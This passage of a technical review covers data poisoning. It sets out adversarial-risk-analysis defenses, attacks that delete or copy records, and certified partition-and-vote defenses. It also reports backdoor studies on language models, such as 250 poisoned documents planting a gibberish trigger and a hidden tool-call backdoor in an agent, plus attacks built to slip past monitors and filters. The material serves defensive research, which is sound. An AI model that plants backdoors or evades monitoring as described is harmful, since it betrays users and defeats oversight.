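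ARA handles this regress with level-k thinking. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, a level-1 player assumes a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player assumes a level-1 opponent. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. Camacho and colleagues also stop at level 2, so their defender faces an attacker who optimizes but treats the defender as non-strategic. If the defender runs out of information at some level, Rios Insua and colleagues suggest using a non-informative distribution for what remains unknown. For a vandal's direction, that would naturally mean equal odds, so the best correction would again be zero.

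### From the attacker's utility to the defender's decision

The equations for poisoning come from the 2020 preprint by Rios Insua and colleagues, who published a journal version, *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, in 2023. The preprint treats poisoning together with attacks during operation, but considering poisoning alone is simpler.

Let T be the clean training data. An attack a turns it into T′ = a(T), which is what the defender receives. The trained model will later have to make a decision d about an input x whose true label is y, such as whether to deliver or block an email. With clean data, the defender would choose the d that maximizes

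ψ(d | x, T) = ∫ u_D(y, d) p(y | x, T) dy

where u_D is the defender's utility and p(y | x, T) is the model's prediction after averaging over the posterior for its parameters. A defender who ignores the attacker puts T′ in place of T. With ARA, the defender does the following instead.

1. Write down the attacker's problem. An attacker who chooses a expects the utility Σ u_A(d, y, a) × p_A(d | x, a(T)), where the sum runs over the defender's possible decisions. Here u_A is the attacker's utility, including the cost of the attack, and p_A is the attacker's belief about what the defender will decide after training on the poisoned data.
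2. Replace u_A and p_A, which the defender doesn't know, with random versions U_A and P_A. Their distributions express the defender's uncertainty.
3. Draw a utility and a belief from these distributions, find the attack that maximizes the attacker's expected utility for that draw, and repeat many times. The share of draws in which attack a comes out best estimates p(a | T), the probability that an attacker who sees T chooses a.
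4. Use the data actually received to turn this forecast into p(a | T′), the probability that a is the attack that produced T′.
5. Choose the decision d that maximizes ∫ ψ(d | x, a⁻¹(T′)) p(a | T′) da. The inverse a⁻¹(T′) is the clean dataset the defender recovers by undoing attack a, so this is an average over the possible clean datasets.

The attacker in this formulation knows x and y in advance. That suits a targeted attack, such as one meant to get a particular email blocked. A poisoner who wanted general damage would have to average over inputs that haven't arrived yet.

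Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, give an example of a random utility, though for attacks during operation rather than training. The attacker's utility is exp(ρ(Y − B)), where Y is the attacker's gain from the defender's decision and B is the cost of the attack. The defender draws ρ, the attacker's appetite for risk, from a uniform distribution between two positive limits.

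The 100 scores can illustrate the simulation. Suppose an attacker gains one point for every 0.01 rise in the published mean. The attacker can do nothing, add ten quiet scores at 1.5 for a gain of 15 points, or add ten loud scores at 6 for a gain of 60. Either attack also subtracts points, and the defender considers any amount from 6 to 16 equally likely. The attacker is sure that quiet poison will get through but thinks the defender may remove loud poison. The defender thinks the attacker is equally likely to put the chance of removal at 60% or 90%. Three draws might come out as follows.

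| Cost | Believed chance that loud poison is removed | Utility of no attack | Utility of quiet poison | Utility of loud poison | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0 | 5 | 14 | Loud |
| 10 | 90% | 0 | 5 | −4 | Quiet |
| 15.5 | 90% | 0 | −0.5 | −9.5 | None |

Over many draws, loud poison is the attacker's best choice 50% of the time, quiet poison 45% and no attack 5%. The attacker has the same goal in every draw, so the spread comes entirely from uncertainty about costs and about what the attacker expects of the defender.

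If the defender looks at the data and finds no cluster of scores near 6, nobody can have added loud poison there, so its probability falls to zero. The other two possibilities keep their relative odds if the data don't favor either one, which leaves a 90% probability of quiet poison and a 10% probability of no attack.

### Correcting the 100 scores

Suppose the defender can learn nothing more about the attack from the data, including its direction. This assumption would be too pessimistic if all ten poisoned scores lay close to 1.5. About 15 scores would then fall between 1.3 and 1.7, where an honest sample has about five, and a defender who knew where to look would notice. A careful attacker would spread the poisoned scores out. The poison that produces the floor of 0.14 on any estimator's error is spread in this way, and the defender cannot determine its direction from the scores alone.

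The defender's forecast now does all the work. Quiet poison raises the mean by 0.15 with a probability of 90%, so the average shift is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, and subtracting this amount is the Bayes action for squared error. Ignoring sampling noise, the mean squared bias is

- 0.9 × 0.15² = 0.02025 without the correction, and
- 0.9 × 0.015² + 0.1 × 0.135² = 0.002025 with it.

The correction removes 90% of the expected squared bias. With sampling noise included, the typical error falls from 0.17 to 0.11, close to the 0.10 of an unpoisoned sample. Under the same odds, the typical error is about 0.18 for the median and about 0.20 for the density-power estimate with γ = 0.5. Neither estimator uses the information that any attacker would push the scores up.

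If the attacker is equally likely to raise or lower the scores, the average shift is zero, so the best correction is zero. The mean squared bias stays at 0.0225, even though the defender knows that there is an attack and exactly how large it is. In general, if the attacker raises the scores with probability p and lowers them with probability r, the best correction is to subtract 0.15 × (p − r), which reduces the mean squared bias by the square of that amount. If p is 70% and r is 30%, the defender subtracts 0.06 and removes 16% of the mean squared bias.

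These gains assume that the defender's probabilities are right. A correction based on wrong probabilities can give a worse estimate than the uncorrected mean.

### Attacks that cannot be undone

The preprint assumes that attacks are deterministic, so a given attack always has the same effect on the same data, and invertible, so a defender who knew the attack could recover the clean data exactly. Without invertibility, a⁻¹(T′) is not a single dataset, so the formula in the last step is not well defined.

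Some poisoning attacks are invertible. If the defender knew which ten records the attacker had added, removing them would restore T. If the attacker had swapped the "spam" and "not spam" labels on known records, swapping them again would also restore T. But an attacker who marks a thousand emails as "not spam", regardless of their previous labels, destroys those labels. Deletion also destroys information, because many clean datasets become the same T′ once an attacker removes the records that distinguish them.

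For such attacks the defender has to average over clean datasets directly, choosing the d that maximizes

∫ ψ(d | x, T) p(T | T′) dT, with p(T | T′) ∝ p(T′ | T) p(T)

This is Bayes' rule applied to whole datasets. The first factor, p(T′ | T), is the probability that an attacker who saw T would turn it into T′. The defender computes it by summing p(a | T) over all attacks a that turn T into T′, so the calculation also covers attackers who act at random. The second factor, p(T), is how plausible T is as a clean dataset.

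For example, suppose an attacker deletes the ten highest of 100 clean scores. The other 90 have a mean of about −0.195, and the highest of them is about 1.28. Even a defender who knows exactly what the attacker did can't restore the missing scores, but does know that all of them were above 1.28. If θ is 0, scores above that point average about 1.755, and filling them in gives a mean of

(90 × (−0.195) + 10 × 1.755) / 100 = 0

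This agrees with the value of θ that produced it, and no other value of θ agrees with the result it produces. So averaging over the possible clean datasets recovers the right answer, even though the missing scores remain unknown. Treating a single set of guesses as real data could give a posterior with the same center, but it would be too narrow.

This requires the defender to make stronger assumptions about the clean data. Computing p(T) requires a model that gives a probability to entire records, so a defender of a spam filter would need a model of how people write emails as well as a model of which emails are spam. In their work on operation-time attacks, Rios Insua and colleagues describe a similar requirement as a main limitation of their classifier, because it restricted them to explicit models such as naive Bayes, which treats the words in an email as independent once the email's class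 is known. A mistake in the model of the clean data could make an unusual but clean dataset look poisoned.

### What it costs to compute

Averaging over possible clean datasets takes a lot of computation even for tiny problems. If an attacker has replaced ten of 100 records, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, and each set could have replaced many different originals. A defender would have to sample from these possibilities, as Verdinelli and Wasserman did with outlier labels. Their outlier model had a fixed form, but under ARA the probability of the observed dataset T′ depends on what an attacker would have done with each candidate clean dataset T.

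The defender has to rerun the attacker simulation for every candidate dataset. Each simulation draws the attacker's utility and beliefs many times, and each draw requires a search for the best attack. Evaluating an attack means predicting how the defender's model would behave after training on the resulting data. With 1,000 candidate datasets, 1,000 draws and 100 possible attacks, a direct calculation would require training the model 100 million times, which would take about three years at one second per run.

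Augmented probability simulation can reduce the cost of the search. Ordinarily, the defender simulates many attacks to estimate the expected utility of one decision, then does the same for the next decision, and so on. Camacho and colleagues combine the two tasks by treating the decision itself as a random variable. Writing z for the outcome, and assuming the defender's utility is always positive, they define the distribution

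π(d, a, z) ∝ u_D(d, z) × p_D(z | d, a) × p_D(a)

Summing over attacks and outcomes leaves a distribution over decisions that is proportional to their expected utility. The best decision is therefore its mode, the point where its density is highest. A sampler can find the mode as follows:

1. Propose a new decision.
2. Draw an attack from the forecast, and then an outcome given that attack and the proposed decision.
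3. Compare the utility of this outcome with that of the current one. If it is higher, accept the proposal. If it is lower, accept with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. (This is the rule for proposals that are equally likely in both directions.)
4. Repeat many times, and then find where the accepted decisions are densest.

The sampler spends most of its time on good decisions. The same technique finds the attacker's best attack for each random draw of utilities and beliefs. Camacho and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge and apply them to games with several stages and continuous choices.

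The scale of the utility affects how well the sampler separates good decisions from mediocre ones. In the 100-score example, if utility is 1 minus the squared bias, subtracting 0.135 has an expected utility of 0.998 and subtracting nothing has 0.980, so the sampler favors the better correction by only about 2%. If the defender considers only corrections from 0 to 0.15 and defines utility as the largest possible loss, 0.0225, minus the squared bias, the ratio of the two expected utilities rises to about nine.

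Even with augmented probability simulation, a defender against poisoning still has to supply p(T) and predict how the model would behave after training on each poisoned dataset. Camacho and colleagues demonstrate the method on a disinformation war, where evaluating an outcome doesn't require training a model.

### Attack studies and defenses

Most existing work on corrupted batches of data solves the attacker's problem. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, use adversarial risk analysis to do this for hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence from a visible one, such as the parts of speech behind a string of words. Their attacker is uncertain about the problem and looks for the changes to a batch of observations that best distort the defender's inferences about the hidden states. They develop three ways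 of finding good attacks, compare their quality and running time, and try them on a part-of-speech tagger.

Caballero and colleagues test no defense, and present their attacks as a reason to develop one. Their attacks are also not strictly training-data poisoning, because the defender's model already has its parameters. The researchers explicitly set aside the problem of learning those parameters from data.

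*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) studies attacks on models that forecast a series from its own recent values. The adversary makes limited changes to the values fed into a fixed, known model to pull its forecasts toward a chosen target. The adversary knows everything relevant about the forecaster, so this isn't an ARA study. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) extends the idea to models that keep learning from new observations, and changes the attacker's aim from moving a forecast to changing a decision.

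In one of Naveiro's examples, a company decides whether to buy an advertisement on a web page. The advertisement costs 100 and earns 0.95 per visitor, so it is worth buying if the company expects more than about 105 visitors. The forecast from clean data is about 80 visitors. An insider who adds a few fake visits in each of the last 20 periods before the decision pushes the forecast above 105, so the company buys it. In another example, false sales figures cut a supermarket's planned weekend stock from 136 units to 116.

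The defenders in these examples have a monitor that compares the model's recent predictions with those of an alternative model and raises an alarm if the alternative does much better. Naveiro's attacker knows this and chooses false data that the current model predicts well. In the supermarket example, the attacker gradually lowers the weekend sales figures over three weeks without raising an alarm. An attack that kept the changes as small as possible would have triggered the alarm. Naveiro proposes no improved monitor and leaves the case of attackers with limited knowledge to future work.

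Batch acceptance, where a defender decides whether to admit a batch of items to a system, is an exception because here researchers solve the defender's problem. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Batch Acceptance Problems*, González-Ortega, Soyer and colleagues (2021) consider an adversary who can inject faulty items or make good items faulty. They derive optimal acceptance policies against a combination of these attacks and illustrate them with spam reviews. Deciding whether to admit a batch is simpler than deciding what to learn from it.

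The most recent attack studies consider attackers who delete and copy honest records. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, steer a posterior toward a distribution the attacker chooses. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, target the defender's decision directly, assuming an attacker who knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and the defender's utility.

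ARA-style defenses exist for attacks during operation. On a public spam dataset, for example, the classifier of Ríos Insua and colleagues was 92% accurate, compared with 76% for ordinary naive Bayes under attack. But they assumed clean training data, so this result doesn't show how well ARA defends against poisoning. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) makes the same assumption. One of its defenses averages over imaginary attacks on each example during training, but it does this to prepare the model for corrupted inputs later.

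For training-data poisoning, the attacker's half of ARA has been partly developed, but the defender's half is still mostly theoretical. Researchers can find the best attack in particular models, usually for a fully informed attacker with a known goal. The defender's equations date from 2020, but Rios Insua and colleagues leave p(a | T′) to be worked out for each problem, and their only worked example in supervised learning is an operation-time attack. None of these studies forecasts poisoning from random utilities, averages over possible clean training sets and then measures the resulting model's performance.

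The attack studies could supply one of the missing parts. Naveiro and colleagues search for the best deletions and copies with a gradient method that needs only samples from the posterior, which takes much less computation than trying every attack. A defender could run this search many times, with a different attacker goal each time, and use the results as a forecast. Naveiro and colleagues suggest a more modest defensive use, checking how few records an attacker would have to delete or copy to change a decision.

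## Whether a fraction of the data measures an attacker's power

Robust statisticians measure an attack by ε, the poisoned share of the data. By this measure, a developer can weaken an attacker by collecting more clean data. An attacker who plants 250 documents has an ε of 0.025 in a dataset of 10,000 documents but only 0.00000025 in a dataset of a billion, where an error bound of order ε looks negligible.

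This reasoning works for averages, but several recent experiments suggest that it doesn't work for backdoors.

### Counting poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all the largest, trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest therefore each trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as a 600-million-parameter model at the same ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

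An attack counted as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest models, although the poisoned share of their data was about 22 times smaller.

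Model size and dataset size grew together in these experiments. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean data. Souly and colleagues partly separated the two effects by also training some of the smaller models on half or double the usual data, which made little difference. They also fine-tuned a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

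An attack's success depends on how the poisoned examples are spread across training batches as well as on how many there are. When the researchers packed many into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar threshold for a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent also made the call without the trigger, so a defender could detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

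### Why more clean data may not help

A simple spam filter shows how a constant count can be enough. Suppose the filter estimates the chance that a message containing a certain word is legitimate as

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

where a is the number of legitimate training messages with that word and b is the number of spam messages with it. An attacker invents a word and gets 250 messages containing it into the training data, all labeled legitimate. The estimate is then 251/252, or 99.6%. Another million clean messages would not change this, because none of them contains the word. Among the messages that matter, the poisoned share is 100% however large the dataset grows.

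The attack fails if the word is common enough in clean data. If it appears in one in 10,000 spam messages, a million spam messages include 100 examples of it, and the estimate falls to 71%. A hundred million spam messages include 10,000 examples, and the estimate falls to 2%. A language model is much more complicated than a table of word counts, but the same problem arises because ordinary text contains few or no examples that contradict the attacker's rule.

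### The count depends on the behavior

The figure of 250 documents applies to a crude behavior that Souly and colleagues measured during pretraining. They did not test whether the behavior would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

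A more demanding behavior seems to need more poison. In the experiment with "anthropic" file paths described earlier, from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each prompt after the clean training and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. When poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model (4 billion parameters) and 13.1% for the smallest (0.6 billion). With a rare string as the trigger instead of a file path, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%.

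Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison for the rare-string version to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens. The backdoor survived but succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The documents were short and totaled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Roughly the same amount of text that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' work therefore had little effect when the attacker wanted a specific command to survive clean training. Since every model in Hu and colleagues' experiment used the same amount of data, the results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data made the difference.

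*ToxScreen* (2026) reports no clear pattern in which backdoors take hold across goals, planting methods and model sizes. For example, a backdoor that made models misclassify text was the most broadly successful, but it worked on only 2 to 15% of triggered prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, which was the model most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped it from refusing requests. A defender therefore can't treat 250, or any other number, as a safe limit for all backdoors. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that adding clean data doesn't reliably dilute a rare trigger.

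### What average error leaves out

Guarantees about average error can hold even when a backdoor works perfectly. If a trigger appears in a share q of the inputs, then

average error = (1 − q) × error on ordinary inputs + q × error on triggered inputs

If one in a million clean inputs contains the trigger, a backdoor that works every time adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the average error. The certified limit of 7% that Steinhardt and colleagues computed for one of their classifiers would allow this. To rule out complete failure on triggered inputs, a guarantee would have to limit the average error to less than the fraction of clean inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, no limit on the average error over clean data can rule out the backdoor.

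False information about a narrow topic causes a similar problem without any trigger. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a popular training dataset in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false information made up 0.001% of the data, but harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

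The poisoned fraction of a dataset understates an attacker's power over a single topic, because most of the dataset is about other things. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports in its supplement how often medical terms appear in The Pile, a large public collection of text. The names of specific medications are among the rarest of these terms. Suppose a dataset has 10 million documents, of which 200 discuss a certain drug. An attacker who adds 100 false documents about the drug has poisoned only 0.001% of the dataset but a third of the documents about the drug.

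The share is a much better measure when the attacker wants indiscriminate damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with varying amounts of randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

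In simple models the exponent a should be 2. A small share of poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. In the 100-score example, loud poison at 6 shifts the plain mean by 6ε, so the squared error is 36ε². Halving ε from 0.10 to 0.05 cuts this error from 0.36 to 0.09.

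Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to the influence of rare examples. C and a also changed with model size and training length. A developer who knows ε therefore still needs experiments to predict the damage, but can expect less damage as ε falls.

### Attacks that use only genuine records

An attacker can also work with genuine records alone, by deleting or copying them. Carreau and colleagues describe these attacks on Bayesian inference by giving each record a weight wᵢ, which is a whole number. The weight is 0 if the attacker deletes the record, 1 if they leave it alone, and k if they turn it into k identical records. The defender, who doesn't know about the attack, computes the posterior

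p_w(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ p(yᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

Wang and colleagues used weights in the same way to protect a posterior, but here the attacker chooses them. The attack has to satisfy

Σ |wᵢ − 1| ≤ B and wᵢ ≤ L

where B is the total number of deletions and extra copies and L is the largest number of times any record may appear. The limits represent the attacker's resources and desire to avoid detection.

Each record supports some values of θ more than others, so changing its weight moves the posterior. In their work on steering Bayesian decisions, Naveiro and colleagues give an exact formula for the effect of a small change in weight on the posterior average of any quantity h(θ):

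d E[h(θ)] / dwᵢ = Cov(h(θ), log p(yᵢ | θ))

The covariance is taken over the posterior. In the 100-score example, with no poison and a flat prior, it equals yᵢ/100 when h(θ) = θ. Deleting a score of 2 therefore lowers the posterior mean by about 0.02, while deleting a score near 0 has almost no effect. In more complicated models, a record's influence depends on every other record and can be hard to guess from the record alone.

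The table gives results for four of the public datasets on which the two groups tested their attacks.

| Dataset | Records changed | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 404 records | 30 deleted or copied (7%) | Effect of number of rooms | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Mexican microcredit trial, 16,560 businesses | 20 deleted or copied (0.12%) | Effect of credit on profit | −4.71 | 6.28 |
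| Meuse river soil, 152 samples | 20 deleted (13%) | Effect of frequent flooding on zinc | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Minnesota radon survey, 919 homes | 7 deleted (0.76%) | Expected health cost for one home | 2,188 | 1,976 |

In the microcredit trial, the 95% interval for the effect on profit originally just included zero. After Carreau and colleagues made 20 changes to the data, it ran from 0.02 to 12.43, which would suggest that credit raises profits. A few extreme records probably account for this. If about half the businesses received the treatment, moving the estimated effect by 11 requires shifting a group's total profit by about 91,000, an average of about 4,500 for each change. Carreau and colleagues also found in simulations that noisy data are easier to manipulate.

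Naveiro and colleagues found that the soil attack deleted sites spread along the river, including both frequently and rarely flooded places, so it did not rely on obvious outliers. Before the attack, the 95% interval for the flooding effect ran from 0.18 to 0.66. Afterward, it ran from −0.21 to 0.30 and included zero. A simpler attack scored each site separately by how strongly it supported the flooding effect and deleted the top 20, but it worked much less well.

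In the radon example, a regulator must decide whether to require work that costs 2,000 to reduce radon in a new home in Lake County. The regulator requires it if the expected health cost of doing nothing is higher. The attacker deletes the data for seven homes in five other counties. This affects Lake County because the model estimates all counties together, using data from the rest to inform estimates for counties with few measurements. The deletions lower both the predicted radon level in Lake County and the predicted probability of very high levels. The expected health cost falls below 2,000, so the regulator does not require the work.

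Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the original decision there was fairly close. The attacker had to lower the expected cost by only about 9%, so the result doesn't mean that seven deletions could reverse every decision based on the survey. In both studies the attacker also knew the data and the model fully, though this may not always be necessary. On the Boston data, Carreau and colleagues found that attacks designed for two different priors changed similar records.

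### Close conclusions

For attacks on a conclusion, neither a fixed count nor a fixed share describes what the attacker needs. Suppose a defender has n clean scores from Normal(θ, 1) and an attacker deletes the highest ones. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√n, so it takes a smaller and smaller shift to move the estimate by one standard deviation as n grows. The attacker needs to delete

- about 5 of 100 scores
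- about 33 of 10,000 scores
- about 270 of a million scores.

The count grows, but the share falls from 5% to 0.027%. A bound based on ε correctly shows that the estimate moves only 0.001 in the last case. But if the defender acts on whether θ is above a threshold, and the estimate is just over it, a shift of 0.001 may change the decision.

Limiting each record's influence helps somewhat. When an attacker deletes the ten most influential of 100 clean scores, the mean moves by about 0.20, the density-power estimate with γ = 0.5 by 0.15, and the median by 0.13. The improvement should be larger for data like the microcredit profits, where a few records are far more extreme than a normal distribution would produce.

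Other defenses are poorly suited to deletion attacks. The spectral filter can remove records but can't restore missing ones, and the ARA equations that assume invertible attacks don't apply to deletion. Removing duplicates would stop some copying, but Carreau and colleagues point out that real datasets often contain genuine duplicates and that an attacker can switch to deletions.

### Partition and vote

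Worst-case theory can also measure an attacker's power by the number of poisoned records instead of their share of the training data. The best-known method is deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every prediction. Because each record belongs to only one part, changing it can affect at most one vote.

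For example, suppose 11 models vote 8 to 3 that an email is legitimate. The table shows the worst case, in which each changed record turns a "legitimate" vote into a "spam" vote.

| Records changed | Legitimate | Spam | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Legitimate |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Legitimate |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Spam |

The prediction is certified against any two changes. In general, a prediction is safe against k changes if the winner leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, since each change can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

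This rule doesn't depend on the number of records in the dataset, whether the attacker adds or deletes records, or what the attacker hopes to achieve. The guarantee covers the one email in question, so it holds even if the attack leaves average accuracy unchanged. It also holds if the email contains a trigger. The defender doesn't need clean data to compute it. If the training data already contain two changes, the 8-to-3 result shows that the clean data would have given the same decision. That decision could still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only the effect of poisoning.

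The defender must assign records to parts by a rule that depends only on each record's own content. If the rule used a record's position in a list, inserting one record could move every later record to a different part and change many votes. With a content-based rule, identical copies of a record go to the same part, so even a thousand copies can change only one vote.

The regulator in the radon example could use this method too. Certifying a decision against seven deletions would require at least 15 models, each trained on about 61 homes, to give the same answer. Models trained on so few homes would probably disagree about a close case such as Lake County. The method would then give no certificate, but the regulator would at least learn that a few records could matter.

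### When targeted guarantees are possible

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) studied when a learner can protect individual predictions from an attacker who knows which input will come next. They proved that if a class of models is learnable without an attack, it remains learnable with certificates as long as the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset. If the budget is a constant share of the dataset, this is impossible in general, and for some problems the attacker can push the expected error toward 100%.

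Partitioning shows why it matters how fast the attacker's budget grows with the dataset. Suppose an attacker can change 1,000 of a million records, or √n of n. The defender can split the data into 10,000 parts of 100 records each, train a model on each part, and take a majority vote. The attacker then controls at most 10% of the votes, and can change a correct decision between two classes only on inputs where at least 40% of the models are already wrong. If the models have an average error of 1%, at most 1%/0.4, or 2.5%, of inputs meet this condition. As n grows, the defender can enlarge the parts and keep the attacker to 10% of the votes, so the error can fall toward zero.

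Suppose the attacker can always change 1% of the records. To outvote the models trained on changed records, the defender must split the data into more than twice as many parts as there are changed records. Each part then has fewer than 50 records however large the dataset becomes, so more data can't make the individual models more accurate.

Gao and colleagues also tested models without partitioning. Models with higher standard accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, were often more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Two common methods for preventing overfitting did not help.

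### Current certificates

The largest certified numbers depend on the task and on what the attacker may change. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes partitioning as the state of the art for general poisoning and improves it for attackers who can only change labels. The standard certificate assumes that one changed label can reverse a model's vote, but their method calculates how many changes each model can withstand. If every model in the 8-to-3 vote needed at least four changed labels to reverse its vote, an attacker would need at least 12 changes to win, and the prediction would be certified against 11.

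On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their method with 10 parts certified up to 26.5% more label changes for the median test image than the standard method with 1,000 parts. Their main results use an idealized neural network of infinite width, for which they can compute exact certificates. Exact certificates reduce the need for many small parts, one of the main drawbacks of the standard method.

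Partitioning can severely reduce accuracy when training data are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports results for models that classify items using the links between them. On the Cora-ML dataset, partitioning the labels into 100 parts in the ordinary way reduced accuracy to just over 20%, even without an attack. A new method generally raised it to between 70 and 80%. But if the attacker could change both labels and links, the data allowed only about ten parts, and the certificates gave almost no protection against even one change.

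Language models pose a further problem because many different answers can be equally acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes stability, which means poisoning can't change the output, from validity, which means it can't produce a specified harmful output. Suppose 12 models vote on the next word, with six votes for "send", five for "transfer" and one for "delete". The output isn't stable, because a single changed record could replace "send" with "transfer". But the attacker needs four changes to make "delete" win outright, since three produce at best a three-way tie. If only "delete" would be harmful, the output is much safer than you would conclude from its stability certificate.

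Ghitu and Wicker applied this approach to models trained on partitioned fine-tuning data and certified that an agent's tool calls would remain valid if as much as 0.5% of the dataset were changed. In tests allowing up to nine changes, they certified validity more than 90% of the time over stretches of 20 or more tokens. Partitioning also reduced the measured success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every answer requires running many models.

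These certificates are still far from covering the pretraining attacks. Certifying against 250 changed documents requires a lead of 501 votes and therefore at least 501 models. If a developer split 260 billion tokens among those models, each would get about 520 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters.

Partitioning may protect against backdoors much better than it can certify. Dividing the data leaves the expected poisoned share of each part unchanged but greatly reduces the number of poisoned documents in each. If 250 poisoned documents were spread at random across 501 parts, most parts would get none or one, far fewer than the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who knew the assignment rule could concentrate the poison in one part, but would then control only one vote. Nobody has tested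 this for large-scale pretraining, and the small models trained on each part might learn from poison differently.

### Matching the budget to the aim

The best budget for describing an attacker depends on what the attacker wants.

| Attacker's aim | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Make the model worse at everything | Poisoned share of all the data |
| Spread false claims about a narrow topic | Poisoned share of the data on that topic |
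| Plant a backdoor with a rare trigger | Number of poisoned records |
| Change one chosen prediction | Number of changed records, compared with the lead in the vote |
| Reverse a conclusion or decision | Fewest changes that would reverse it |

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't safely rely on the poisoned fraction, ε, alone. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, a ceiling of 0.1% on ε allows 260 million poisoned tokens, about 600 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. A ceiling of 250 documents would be more relevant to that backdoor, but it would be hard to enforce on text from the open web, and a defender could infer little from it about more complicated behaviors.

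The fraction is still useful for describing how much of the data an attacker can alter. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. If developers train on more text that outsiders can edit, attackers will be able to plant more documents, but the number they need for a simple backdoor may hardly change.

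## Whether filters can find poison designed to look clean

A filter works only if poison differs from clean data in a way the defender can measure. TRIM relies on large errors, SEVER on coordinated gradients, and Hölder–Bayes on small tail overlap. An attacker who knows or guesses what the defender measures can look for poison that passes the test and still does damage.

### Attacks that defeat sanitization

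Most early poisoning attacks took no account of data sanitization, the removal of suspect records before training, and simple filters stopped them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past it. Their defender scored every example for strangeness, discarded the strangest 5% of each class, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. They tested five scores:

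- L2, the distance from the center of the example's class
- slab, the same distance measured only along the line that joins the two class centers
- loss, how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example
- SVD, how much of the example lies outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data
- k-NN, the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbor.

The attacker could add three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, and had to raise the error whichever score the defender used.

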